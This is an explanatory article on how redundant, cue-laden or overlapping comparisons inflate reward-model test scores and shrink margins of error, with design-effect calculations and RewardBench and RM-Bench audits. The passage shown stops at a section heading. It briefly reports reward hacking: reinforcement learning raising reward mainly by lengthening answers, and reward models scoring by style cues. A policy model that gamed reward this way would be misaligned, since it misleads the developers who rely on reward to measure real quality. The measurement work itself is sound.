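# Redundant comparisons and inflated scores in reward-model test sets

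## What a preference test set measures and how it can repeat itself

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Developers use reward models to train language models and to choose among their answers. They usually test a reward model on a preference test set, which is a collection of comparisons. Each comparison has a prompt, a chosen answer (the one a person or other judge preferred) and a rejected answer. The reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the chosen answer the higher number.

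Comparisons in a preference test set are often redundant, so a score of 90% on 1,000 comparisons may not be the result of 1,000 separate trials. Some comparisons are reworded copies of others, some follow logically from others, some depend on the same superficial feature, and some were already in the reward model's training data. This redundancy can shift the accuracy and make it look more certain than it is.

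### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Most reward models start out as language models. Developers take off the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put a small layer in its place that outputs a single number. They then train the result on comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It turns two scores into a probability. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ is

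$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the model so that the preferences people actually expressed become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all training comparisons of the loss

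$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

with $y_c$ now the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer leads by a wide margin and grows steadily as it falls behind.

Both formulas use only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes neither result, and a reward of 2.1 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration (whether answers with a predicted 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time) and the behaviour of the systems that depend on it. Most published scores measure only pairwise accuracy.

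*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, with no retraining. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, scoring candidate examples and discarding the weak ones. Typically no person checks the individual answers, so the reward model's mistakes carry over into the results.

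### Pairwise accuracy and the "alignment score"

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, and scored it in the way that has since become usual. The reward model scores the two answers separately, a higher score for the chosen one counts as a win, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. For $N$ comparisons,

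$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > r(x_i, y_i^{r})\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. An invented test set of five comparisons shows the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert 5 miles to kilometres | 2.1 | 0.4 | yes |
| Write a note of condolence | 1.3 | 1.2 | yes |
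| Explain to a child why the sky is blue | −0.5 | 0.8 | no |
| Fix the bug in this loop | 3.0 | −1.0 | yes |
| Summarise this news story | 0.2 | 0.9 | no |

With three wins in five comparisons, the model scores 60%, while random scores would average 50%. The condolence note, won by a tenth of a point, counts as much as the bug fix, won by four points, although the Bradley–Terry formula turns these leads into probabilities of 52% and 98%. A score of 100% is not always a sensible target, because the judges disagree with each other. For that reason, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on several older test sets between 60% and 70%.

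Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) call pairwise accuracy the alignment score in *SEAL*. They define it as $a_+ = \sum_i \delta_i / N$, where $\delta_i = 1$ if the chosen answer of pair $i$ outscores the rejected one and $\delta_i = 0$ otherwise. They applied it to two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, using 160,800 pairs from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The earlier model, which had trained only on other data, scored 0.57, and the later one, which had also trained on hh-rlhf, scored 0.74.

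The gain of 17 points is a net figure. Both models got the same 48% of the pairs right and the same 18% wrong; training turned another 26% from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong. Calling the score "alignment" also overstates it, since it measures agreement with the labels of one dataset, in which the two answers are often hard to tell apart. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, the marks favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs.

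### Four kinds of redundancy

Near-duplicates are the most familiar kind. Suppose a test set asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, with 100 °C as the chosen answer and 90 °C as the rejected one, and later asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, with the same two answers. The second comparison is a near-duplicate of the first because it differs only in ways that should not change which answer is better or why. A reward model that gets one right will nearly always get the other right too, though wording does have some effect. When Revel and colleagues used a small language model to reword a random 1% of their pairs while keeping the meaning, the later reward model scored 0.71 instead of 0.74.

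A comparison can be implied by others that it need not resemble. Say a judge ranks three wedding toasts, A above B above C, and the test set stores all three resulting comparisons. A reward model that gives each toast one number, and puts A above B and B above C, must also put A above C. If it gets both of those comparisons wrong, it must get the third wrong too. The third adds information only when the model gets exactly one of the first two right. This depends on the reward being a single number per answer. A language model that judges two answers side by side can contradict itself, so its first two judgments don't determine the third. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives a more general version, in which each test item is a constraint on the reward function, and an item is redundant if removing it leaves the same set of reward functions able to pass.

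Rankings produce many such comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. With nine answers, a reward model that gets the eight neighbouring pairs right automatically gets the other 28 right. The OpenAI team found the comparisons from one prompt so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one training set made the reward model overfit within a single pass. Any test set built from rankings like these will have the same correlation.

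Comparisons that share an answer are correlated even when none implies another. If one chosen answer is compared with three rejected ones and all four are scored at random, the chosen answer wins all three comparisons a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if the comparisons were independent. Real reward models show a similar pattern. Zhou and Li (2026) tested them on sets of four answers in *RMGAP*, and the best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. If the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, that accuracy would put the chosen answer first about 34% of the time, but the best observed rate was 49.27%. Some of the excess may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, but either way the comparisons can't be counted as independent trials.

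Comparisons that share neither wording nor answers can still share a surface cue, such as length. Suppose one comparison is about tax law, one is about pasta and one is about Roman history, and the chosen answer is the longer one in each. A reward model that only counts words gets all three right. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes test items with similar texts from test items on which the same models do well or badly. Comparisons that depend on the same cue can be redundant in the second sense even when their texts are not similar.

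Length deserves particular suspicion because labels and reward models both tend to favour longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that chosen answers are generally longer than rejected ones in 14 commonly used preference datasets. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reward-model scores correlated strongly with length, and on two of the three datasets most of the improvement in reward during reinforcement learning came from answers getting longer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweighted a reward model's training data by length alone, giving less weight to comparisons with a longer chosen answer, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the Easy part of the RM-Bench test set fell by 41 percentage points, to 46.3%, while accuracy on the Hard part rose by 30, to 72.0%. This was an untuned probe and nobody would train a production reward model that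 way, but changing how the model treated length changed its results on a large part of the test set at once.

Sometimes the cue is harder to identify. The model card for the later of the two reward models in *SEAL*, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists an accuracy of 99.88% on a set of synthetic comparisons. The developers suspect that "some kind of surface pattern" makes the better answer trivial to spot. All five reward models on the card score above 99.7% on this set, but between 54% and 69% on Anthropic's human preferences.

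Train-test overlap is redundancy between the test set and the training data. For example, a developer might train a reward model on thousands of coding questions, including one that asks how to reverse a string and comes with a working answer and a faulty one. If the test set contains the same question and answers, scoring the working answer higher may show only that the reward model has memorized the pair.

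*SEAL* is a real example, because its 0.74 comes from 160,800 pairs that the later reward model trained on. *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) gives about 161,000 pairs for the training part of hh-rlhf and only about 8,550 for the test part, so the 160,800 must be training pairs. On held-out Anthropic data, OpenAssistant reports 69.25% for the later model and 55.62% for the earlier one. The later model scores almost five points lower there than on the training pairs, while the earlier model, which had seen neither set, differs by little more than a point. Differences in how the two teams processed the text may explain part of this. Revel and colleagues wanted to know how well the model had learned from its training, and the training pairs are the right ones for that. The 69.25% is the better measure of how the model handles new comparisons.

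### A different score, or only a more certain-looking one

The five comparisons in the table show when repetition changes a score. Copying every row once leaves the accuracy at 60%, now six in ten, but a margin of error calculated from ten comparisons shrinks without justification. Copying only the miles-to-kilometres row five times raises the accuracy to eight in ten, and copying only the news summary five times lowers it to three in ten, though the reward model is the same. Near-duplicates leave the score unchanged if they repeat wins and losses at the same rate, and otherwise pull it towards the result they repeat more. In both cases they make the score look more certain than it is.

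Implied comparisons overstate certainty in the same way, and they usually also shift the score. A prompt with nine ranked answers supplies six times as many comparisons as a prompt with four, so it has six times the weight. The extra comparisons include pairs of answers far apart in the ranking, which are mostly easier to tell apart than neighbours, so the score tends to rise.

A surface cue can raise or lower the score, depending on how the test set matches the reward model. A bias towards long answers raises accuracy where the chosen answers are long and lowers it where they are short. It also makes the score look more certain than it is, since hundreds of outcomes can depend on that one bias. Overlap with the training data almost always raises the score, but the comparisons may all be distinct from one another and the margin of error correctly calculated. That margin then applies only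 to performance on familiar material, and adding more comparisons from the same source makes that estimate more precise without measuring performance on new material.

An auditor therefore has to ask how many separate facts about the reward model a reported accuracy rests on. Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 comparisons that come from 100 questions, each in ten wordings. In 80 of the questions the chosen answer is the longer one, and in the other 20 the two answers are equally long. A program that picked the answer with more words and tossed a coin for each tie would also average 90% on this test set.

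*BenchScope* (2026) examines a similar question for whole benchmarks. Across 4,576 language models on a public leaderboard, it finds that scores on six benchmarks carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. That calculation measures overlap between tests across many models, whereas the auditor of a single score needs to count the independent comparisons within one test set. The count also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Zhou and Li paraphrase every prompt twice to check whether a reward model ranks the answers in the same order each time. Three wordings of one question are three useful observations for that check, but they are worth little more than one for deciding whether the reward model can judge the answer to the question.

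## How repeated comparisons change a score and its margin of error

Repeated comparisons can shift a score and make it look more precise than it is, and these two effects can be calculated separately. The shift depends on how much weight each question carries, while the false precision depends on how closely the outcomes for copies of the same question agree.

### Repetition as a change of weights

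Sort the $N$ comparisons of a test set into $K$ clusters of near-duplicates, and let a comparison with no near-duplicates form a cluster of one. Cluster $k$ contains $m_k$ comparisons, and the reward model gets a share $a_k$ of them right. Raw accuracy averages over comparisons, so each cluster counts in proportion to its size. Deduplicated accuracy averages over clusters, so each cluster counts once:

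$$A_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k a_k, \qquad A_{\text{dedup}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k.$$

Write $\bar m = N/K$ for the average cluster size. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

$$A_{\text{raw}} - A_{\text{dedup}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\frac{m_k}{\bar m} - 1\Big)a_k = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m,a)}{\bar m}.$$

The covariance is the average over clusters of $(m_k - \bar m)(a_k - A_{\text{dedup}})$. It is positive if the reward model is more accurate on large clusters than on small ones, and negative if it is less accurate. It is zero if accuracy is unrelated to cluster size or all clusters are the same size. So copies inflate a score only if the reward model gets the copied questions right more often than the rest.

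Economists use the same identity to ask whether an industry's productivity is high because its firms are productive or because its productive firms are large. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) applies it to firms in Indonesia.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comparisons. Of these, 600 are unique and the other 400 are 40 questions in ten near-identical versions each, which makes 640 clusters. The table shows how this repetition affects four imaginary reward models.

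| Accuracy on the 400 copies | Accuracy on the 600 unique comparisons | Raw accuracy | Deduplicated accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 75% | 84.2% | 76.4% | +7.8 |
| 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 60% | 75% | 69.0% | 74.1% | −5.1 |
| 60% | 80% | 72.0% | 78.8% | −6.8 |

The copied questions make up 40% of the comparisons but only 40 of the 640 clusters, or 6.25%, so repetition gives them 33.75 percentage points of extra weight. In the top row, accuracy differs by 23 points between copies and unique comparisons, and multiplying that difference by the extra weight gives the 7.8-point gap. In the third row, accuracy is 15 points lower on the copies than on the rest, so the same extra weight lowers the score by 5.1 points.

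The gap between raw and deduplicated accuracy depends on the reward model as well as the test set, so the same set can raise one model's score and lower another's. The models in the first and third rows do equally well on the unique comparisons, but their raw scores differ by 15.2 points and their deduplicated scores by 2.4. The model in the bottom row is 12.2 points behind the one in the top row on raw accuracy but 2.3 points ahead after deduplication.

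Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, writes the same relation as a mixture. Let $d$ be the share of surplus copies, meaning everything beyond the first member of each cluster. Here $d = 360/1000 = 0.36$. Then

$$A_{\text{raw}} = (1-d)\,A_{\text{dedup}} + d\,\beta,$$

where $\beta$ is the accuracy on the surplus copies. For the top row this gives 0.64 × 76.4% + 0.36 × 98% = 84.2%. An auditor can get a quick bound from this formula, since $\beta$ must lie between 0 and 1. If a reward model scores 90% and 5% of the test set is surplus copies, its deduplicated accuracy must lie between 89.5% and 94.7%. With 36% surplus copies and a raw score of 84.2%, it could be as low as 75.3% or as high as 100%, and the auditor has to look at the clusters themselves.

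### Whether the copied questions are easier in practice

Repeated comparisons do not always inflate a score. Allamanis tested a small neural network that predicted the next piece of code in JavaScript files, using a collection in which about a fifth of the files were duplicates. Leaving copies inside the test set hardly changed the results, and Allamanis calls the bias from them "mostly random". The covariance between the number of copies of a file and the model's score on it was therefore close to zero. Test files that also appeared in the training data did raise the scores considerably.

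In a more recent case, the repeated items look harder than the rest. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited collections of human ratings used to test automatic judges of image captions. One test set, Polaris, stores a separate entry for each rating, so 8,726 distinct image-caption pairs become 26,122 entries. About 63% of the pairs have a single rating. That rating is almost always the lowest on the scale, which in these collections usually means the caption plainly doesn't fit the image. The less obvious pairs have several ratings each.

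Those figures imply that the single-rating pairs make up 63% of the distinct items but only about 21% of the entries. A judge that easily spots hopeless captions but has trouble with the others would probably score lower by entry than by pair. Zhang and colleagues measure rank correlation rather than pairwise accuracy, so their results don't give the size of that effect for a reward model. They do show how much the unit of counting matters, since the training set of a sister collection contains 32% of the Polaris test pairs but 68.4% of the test entries.

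### Which average answers the question

Calling the gap "inflation" assumes that each distinct question should count equally, which isn't always true. Medical researchers who assign whole hospitals to a treatment must likewise choose whether to weight patients or hospitals equally. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 patients, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if each patient counts equally and 3 if each cluster does. Both are correct answers to different questions. Consensus guidance for such trials, *CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026), now asks researchers to state which weighting they mean.

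For a reward model, the choice depends on where the repetition came from. If 40% of the messages to a shop's assistant are requests to return a parcel, a test set in which 40% of the comparisons concern returns has the right weights for that shop. Allamanis makes the same distinction for code. Duplicates belong in the test if the tool will be used on duplicated code, as a tool for decoding bundled software libraries would be, but not in a test of code completion. If the copies exist because someone reworded each question ten times, they don't reflect what users will ask, and deduplicated accuracy is the better estimate.

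Even with the right weights, though, the shop's 400 comparisons about returns are not 400 independent pieces of evidence.

### The design effect

A reward model that always returns the same number for the same input gets the same score every time on a fixed test set. The margin of error describes how much that score might have differed if the builders had picked other questions of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model's true accuracy over that pool is $p$ and the $N$ comparisons are independent draws, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. At 85% accuracy on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.2 points.

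Now suppose the comparisons come in clusters of equal size $m$. Record each outcome as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so that each has variance $p(1-p)$. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $N^2$. Outcomes from different clusters have zero covariance. Two outcomes from the same cluster have covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Each of the $N$ comparisons has $m-1$ others in its cluster, so

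$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{N\,p(1-p) + N(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{N^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term the survey statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. Pollsters who interview several people in one household need it for the same reason. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

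Statisticians call $\rho$ the intraclass or intra-cluster correlation. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines it equivalently as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. At $\rho = 0$, knowing one outcome in a cluster doesn't help predict the others, and the design effect is 1. At $\rho = 1$, a reward model gets each cluster entirely right or entirely wrong, and the design effect is $m$.

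A test set might have 100 questions in ten wordings each, with $\rho = 0.8$ and a reward model that is 85% accurate. If the model gets one wording right, it has a 97% chance of getting another wording of the same question right. If it gets the first one wrong, the chance is 17%. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.8 = 8.2$, so the 1,000 comparisons give as much information as about 122 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.1 to 3.2 points and the 95% margin of error from 2.2 to 6.3. All the clusters are the same size, so the covariance is zero and the score needs no correction.

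Adding more wordings would barely help. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $K/\rho$, which is 125 for these 100 questions. One wording of each question gives 100 independent comparisons, the next nine add the equivalent of 22 more, and all further wordings together add three. Adding 25 new questions with one wording each would also raise the effective sample size from 100 to 125.

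*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, has this structure. Its developers made its 600 requests from 60 originals, and they widen its margins of error to allow for that. If $\rho$ were 0.8, the 600 requests would give about as much information as 73 independent ones.

Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when the correlation within them is slight. For $\rho = 0.01$, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a design effect of 1.09 with 10 observations per cluster, about 2 with 100 and about 11 with 1,000. A test set of 10,000 comparisons from ten sources of 1,000 each could therefore be only as informative as about 900 independent comparisons, even if no two of the 10,000 look alike.

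When cluster sizes differ, the formula needs the share $\gamma_k$ of comparisons that sit in clusters of size $k$. Lange, Kasza and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, derive it for medical trials that mix single births with twins and triplets, where each mother's children all get the same treatment:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\sum_k (k-1)\,\gamma_k.$$

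In the earlier example, 40% of the comparisons are in clusters of ten and the rest stand alone, so the design effect is $1 + 3.6\rho$. If every cluster were entirely right or entirely wrong, the design effect would be 4.6, and the 1,000 comparisons would give an estimate only as precise as about 217 independent ones. This is far fewer than the 640 distinct questions in the set because 40 of those questions carry 40% of the weight, so a few unlucky results among them can move the score. Counting each question once would then make the estimate more precise, matching 640 independent comparisons, even though it discards 360 comparisons.

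Lange and colleagues assume that outcomes don't depend on cluster size. This assumption fails when the copies are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose the builders always copy 40 questions and leave 600 uncopied, and $\rho$ is again 1 within the copies. With 98% accuracy on the copies, the standard error of the raw score rises only from 1.2 to 1.4 points, because questions that a reward model almost always gets right add little variation. With 60% accuracy on the copies, it rises from 1.5 to 3.3 points.

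### How closely near-duplicates agree

A standard reward model is a fixed function, so it gives every exact copy of a comparison the same two scores and the same win or loss. This makes $\rho$ equal to 1 for exact copies and, as Miller notes, each cluster acts as a single observation.

Repeating a comparison does reduce the noise in the verdicts, within limits, if the judge is a language model that writes out its verdict. Its words are sampled partly at random, so its verdict may change on identical input. Miller works out a case, corresponding to $\rho = 1/3$, in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

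Even a deterministic reward model can judge near-duplicates differently because their text differs, and reward models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of small changes to comparisons from RewardBench, most of which should not have changed which answer was better. In one example, a leading reward model reversed its preference after a few words changed. Another reward model, trained by the team in the standard way, scored 93.6% on the original chat comparisons and 5.0 points less after a language model paraphrased the prompts and answers. The same paraphrasing lowered its score on safety comparisons by 11.8 points.

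Those chat figures limit $\rho$ to about 0.73, which is the correlation there would be if the model had won every original whose paraphrase it won. Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning, so part of the disagreement could be legitimate. Wu and colleagues also trained a version to give paraphrases similar scores, and it dropped only 1.4 points on chat comparisons. It is a better reward model in that respect, but its results on reworded questions presumably agree more, so a test set full of rewordings has a smaller effective sample size for it.

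Translation is a more drastic rewording. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated 2,869 comparisons into 23 languages, which makes about 66,000. It measured how closely each reward model's choices in other languages matched its choices in English, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance. No model reached 1. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 12, and the 66,000 comparisons would carry as much information as about 5,500 independent ones, about twice the number of originals.

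Design effects have been measured for language models but not for reward models. Miller used three tests to compare ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, while DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or give in to users, tested eight model variants on the same 350 prompts under three sets of instructions. The table gives design effects, which for Miller's tests are the squared ratios of the standard errors.

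| Test | Items | Clusters | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (Miller) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (Miller) | 2,500 | 250 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| Gemini audit (*The Granularity Gap*) | 8,830 | 350 | 5.15 | about 1,716 |
| DROP (Miller) | 9,622 | 588 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |

The MGSM figure implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28, and *The Granularity Gap* reports 0.171. The 0.8 in the worked example is therefore high for translations or for different models' responses to one prompt. It is more plausible for light rewordings scored by a single reward model. An auditor shouldn't borrow a value from another test, since even the two reading tests in the table, RACE-H and DROP, have very different values. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which explains only some of the difference.

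### Small leads on a leaderboard

Suppose a second reward model scores 89% on the 100 questions, each in ten wordings, four points ahead of the first. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements and all 1,000 comparisons as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 2.9 points, so the lead looks real. But with $\rho = 0.8$ for both models, the margin is 8.4 points, and the lead is well within it.

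Published margins of error often depend on the assumption that comparisons are independent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, treats roughly 1,000 comparisons in each subject area as independent. It reports margins of about three points and concludes that its rankings are statistically robust. The assumption may be fair there, since the benchmark appears to have one question per user. But the same calculation would give a similar margin for 100 questions each worded ten ways, and readers couldn't tell the difference from the printed result.

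The 8.4-point margin is a little crude because both models answered the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison is usually more precise. Clusters affect that comparison too. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on faults in industrial equipment, with about 45 questions for each of 118 maintenance rules. Comparing the top two models question by question gave a p-value of 0.154, meaning that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. Comparing them rule by rule gave 0.507. Based on resampling individual questions, *DiagnosticIQ* also calls the top model's advantage over the next two "statistically distinguishable", but the three cannot be told apart in the analysis by rule.

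With an effective sample size of only 122, even the widened margin may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When data were scarce, intervals that allowed for clustering also contained it less often than they should.

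Larger differences between models can remain clear even with wider margins of error. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four language models by their research proposals, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, which corresponds to design effects between 1.2 and 1.6. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

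## Where repetition arises in widely used test sets

Repetition in preference test sets usually comes from building many comparisons out of fewer prompts, for instance by translating a problem or pairing off many answers to one question. Outright copies are rare. Some builders do this on purpose, to test whether a reward model's choice stays the same across versions. In other cases, the repetition results from reusing older data. Papers tend to report the number of comparisons first, and readers often have to calculate the number of distinct prompts.

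### RewardBench: 164 coding problems, 984 comparisons

Lambert and colleagues put RewardBench together in 2024, largely from prompts and answers that already existed. It is now mainly of historical interest, though later test sets have borrowed much of its material. It has 2,985 comparisons in 23 subsets, the same count that Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, give. (The figure of 2,958 in one of RewardBench's appendices looks like a slip, since the subsets add up to 2,985.)

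A third of RewardBench's comparisons are about code. They come from HumanEvalPack, which Muennighoff and colleagues made in 2023 by translating HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python exercises, into C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust. The team also planted much the same bug in every version of a solution. RewardBench uses the working code as the chosen answer and the buggy code as the rejected one, so its 984 coding comparisons cover the same 164 problems in six languages.

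These problems have less influence on the headline score than their number suggests, because Lambert and colleagues average over sections:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

RewardBench's score is a weighted average of five sections. Four have full weight, and the fifth, Prior Sets, has half weight because its labels are noisy. Prior Sets is a group of older test sets that are not among the benchmark's 2,985 comparisons. Code and mathematics each make up half of the Reasoning section, so code accounts for 0.5/4.5, or one ninth, of the score. Without Prior Sets, it would account for one eighth.

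| Part of RewardBench | Comparisons | Share of the 2,985 | Share of headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 12.0% | 22.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| Safety | 740 | 24.8% | 22.2% |
| Reasoning: mathematics | 447 | 15.0% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning: code | 984 | 33.0% | 11.1% |
| Prior Sets | separate | – | 11.1% |

Getting a coding problem wrong in all six languages lowers a reward model's score by 0.068 points, close to the 0.062 points for one wrong chat comparison. Lambert and colleagues chose the weights to balance code against mathematics, but the effect is nearly the same as counting each coding problem once. An auditor who instead averages all 2,985 individual results counts each coding problem six times. The weights don't reduce the margin of error, since the accuracy on code still depends on 164 problems.

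The six versions of a problem don't always produce the same outcome. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the later of the two that Revel and colleagues studied, got one of the 164 comparisons right in one language and all 164 in another. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from something about the languages or the way the code was laid out. The model's results cluster by language far more than by problem, which an auditor who grouped the comparisons only by problem would miss.

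RewardBench's chat comparisons also repeat questions, but less than its code comparisons do. Three subsets take 105 comparisons from the opening questions of MT-Bench, a chatbot test with 80 questions, so at least 25 comparisons reuse a question. Excluding these repeats and those in the code comparisons, RewardBench has at most 2,140 distinct problems.

### One cue for a whole subset

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give two examples of artifacts (accidental features of the data that can bias the result) in RewardBench. One is in the mathematics subset, where the chosen answers put the final result inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, while the rejected answers put it after the heading "# Answer". If this pattern has no exceptions, a program that only looks for `\boxed{}` would get all 447 comparisons right, and its headline score would be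 5.6 points higher than if it had guessed at random on them.

Such a cue can also work against a reward model. The DeBERTa model won 4.3% of the mathematics comparisons, and another early reward model, PKU-Alignment's Beaver, won 8.7%. A model with no mathematical ability and no other preference would win about half. Both models must have been responding to some consistent difference between the chosen answers, which are reference solutions, and the rejected ones, which a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote. The difference could be the box, length or general style. Whatever it is, the 447 results mostly reflect a single preference of the reward model and are weak evidence of whether it can check a proof.

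The other artifact is in Chat Hard, where GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of the prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Any quirk in GPT-4's judgments can recur across many otherwise unrelated comparisons, and it may not be visible in the text of the answers.

Different comparisons can also take their answers from the same models. In Chat, 290 of the 358 comparisons come from three subsets, each of which uses its own pair of language models for every comparison. In the easiest subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. A reward model that recognises the stronger model's style can pick the chosen answer without judging the content. Lambert and colleagues removed the most obvious cue, length, from one of the three subsets by choosing two models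 whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters.

The safety comparisons are better protected against a reward model that scores well just by preferring refusals. In 354 of them, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request. In another 250, the request only sounds dangerous and the refusal is the rejected answer. A reward model that always preferred refusals would get 59% of these comparisons right, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

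### RM-Bench: style variants on purpose

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes repetition by design. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, most of them written by GPT-4o, and each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each good version with each bad version gives nine comparisons per prompt, or 11,943 for the 1,327 prompts listed in the paper's table of statistics.

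An example about Schrödinger's cat shows why nine comparisons can be more useful than one. A short, correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and another makes the same mistake at greater length. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the long wrong answer 4.66. Comparing only the short answers would not have revealed the model's bias toward longer ones.

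Liu and colleagues use the variation in style to group the nine results. Easy accuracy covers the three pairings in which the good answer is more elaborate in style, Normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy covers the three in which the bad answer is more elaborate. Every prompt has the same number of pairings, so the repetition doesn't shift the score within a subject area.

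The repetition does affect the margin of error on the overall average. Treating all nine pairings as independent usually makes the margin too narrow, but it can also make it too wide. A model that scores only style would get the three easy pairings right and the three hard ones wrong on every prompt, so its average would hardly vary between prompts, less than it would if the pairings were independent.

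RM-Bench also contains repetition unrelated to style. Its 228 coding prompts come from HumanEvalPack, which has only 164 problems, so at least 64 of the prompts must repeat a problem from another prompt in a different programming language. With nine pairings per prompt, there are 2,052 coding comparisons on at most 164 problems. This repetition is accidental and serves no purpose in any of the three accuracies.

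The counts are a little uncertain. Liu and colleagues mention 183 chat prompts in their text but list 129 in the table. They also report drawing 447 mathematics prompts but having 529 test items after filtering, so either a number is wrong or some prompts appear more than once.

### Many answers to one prompt: PPE and RMB

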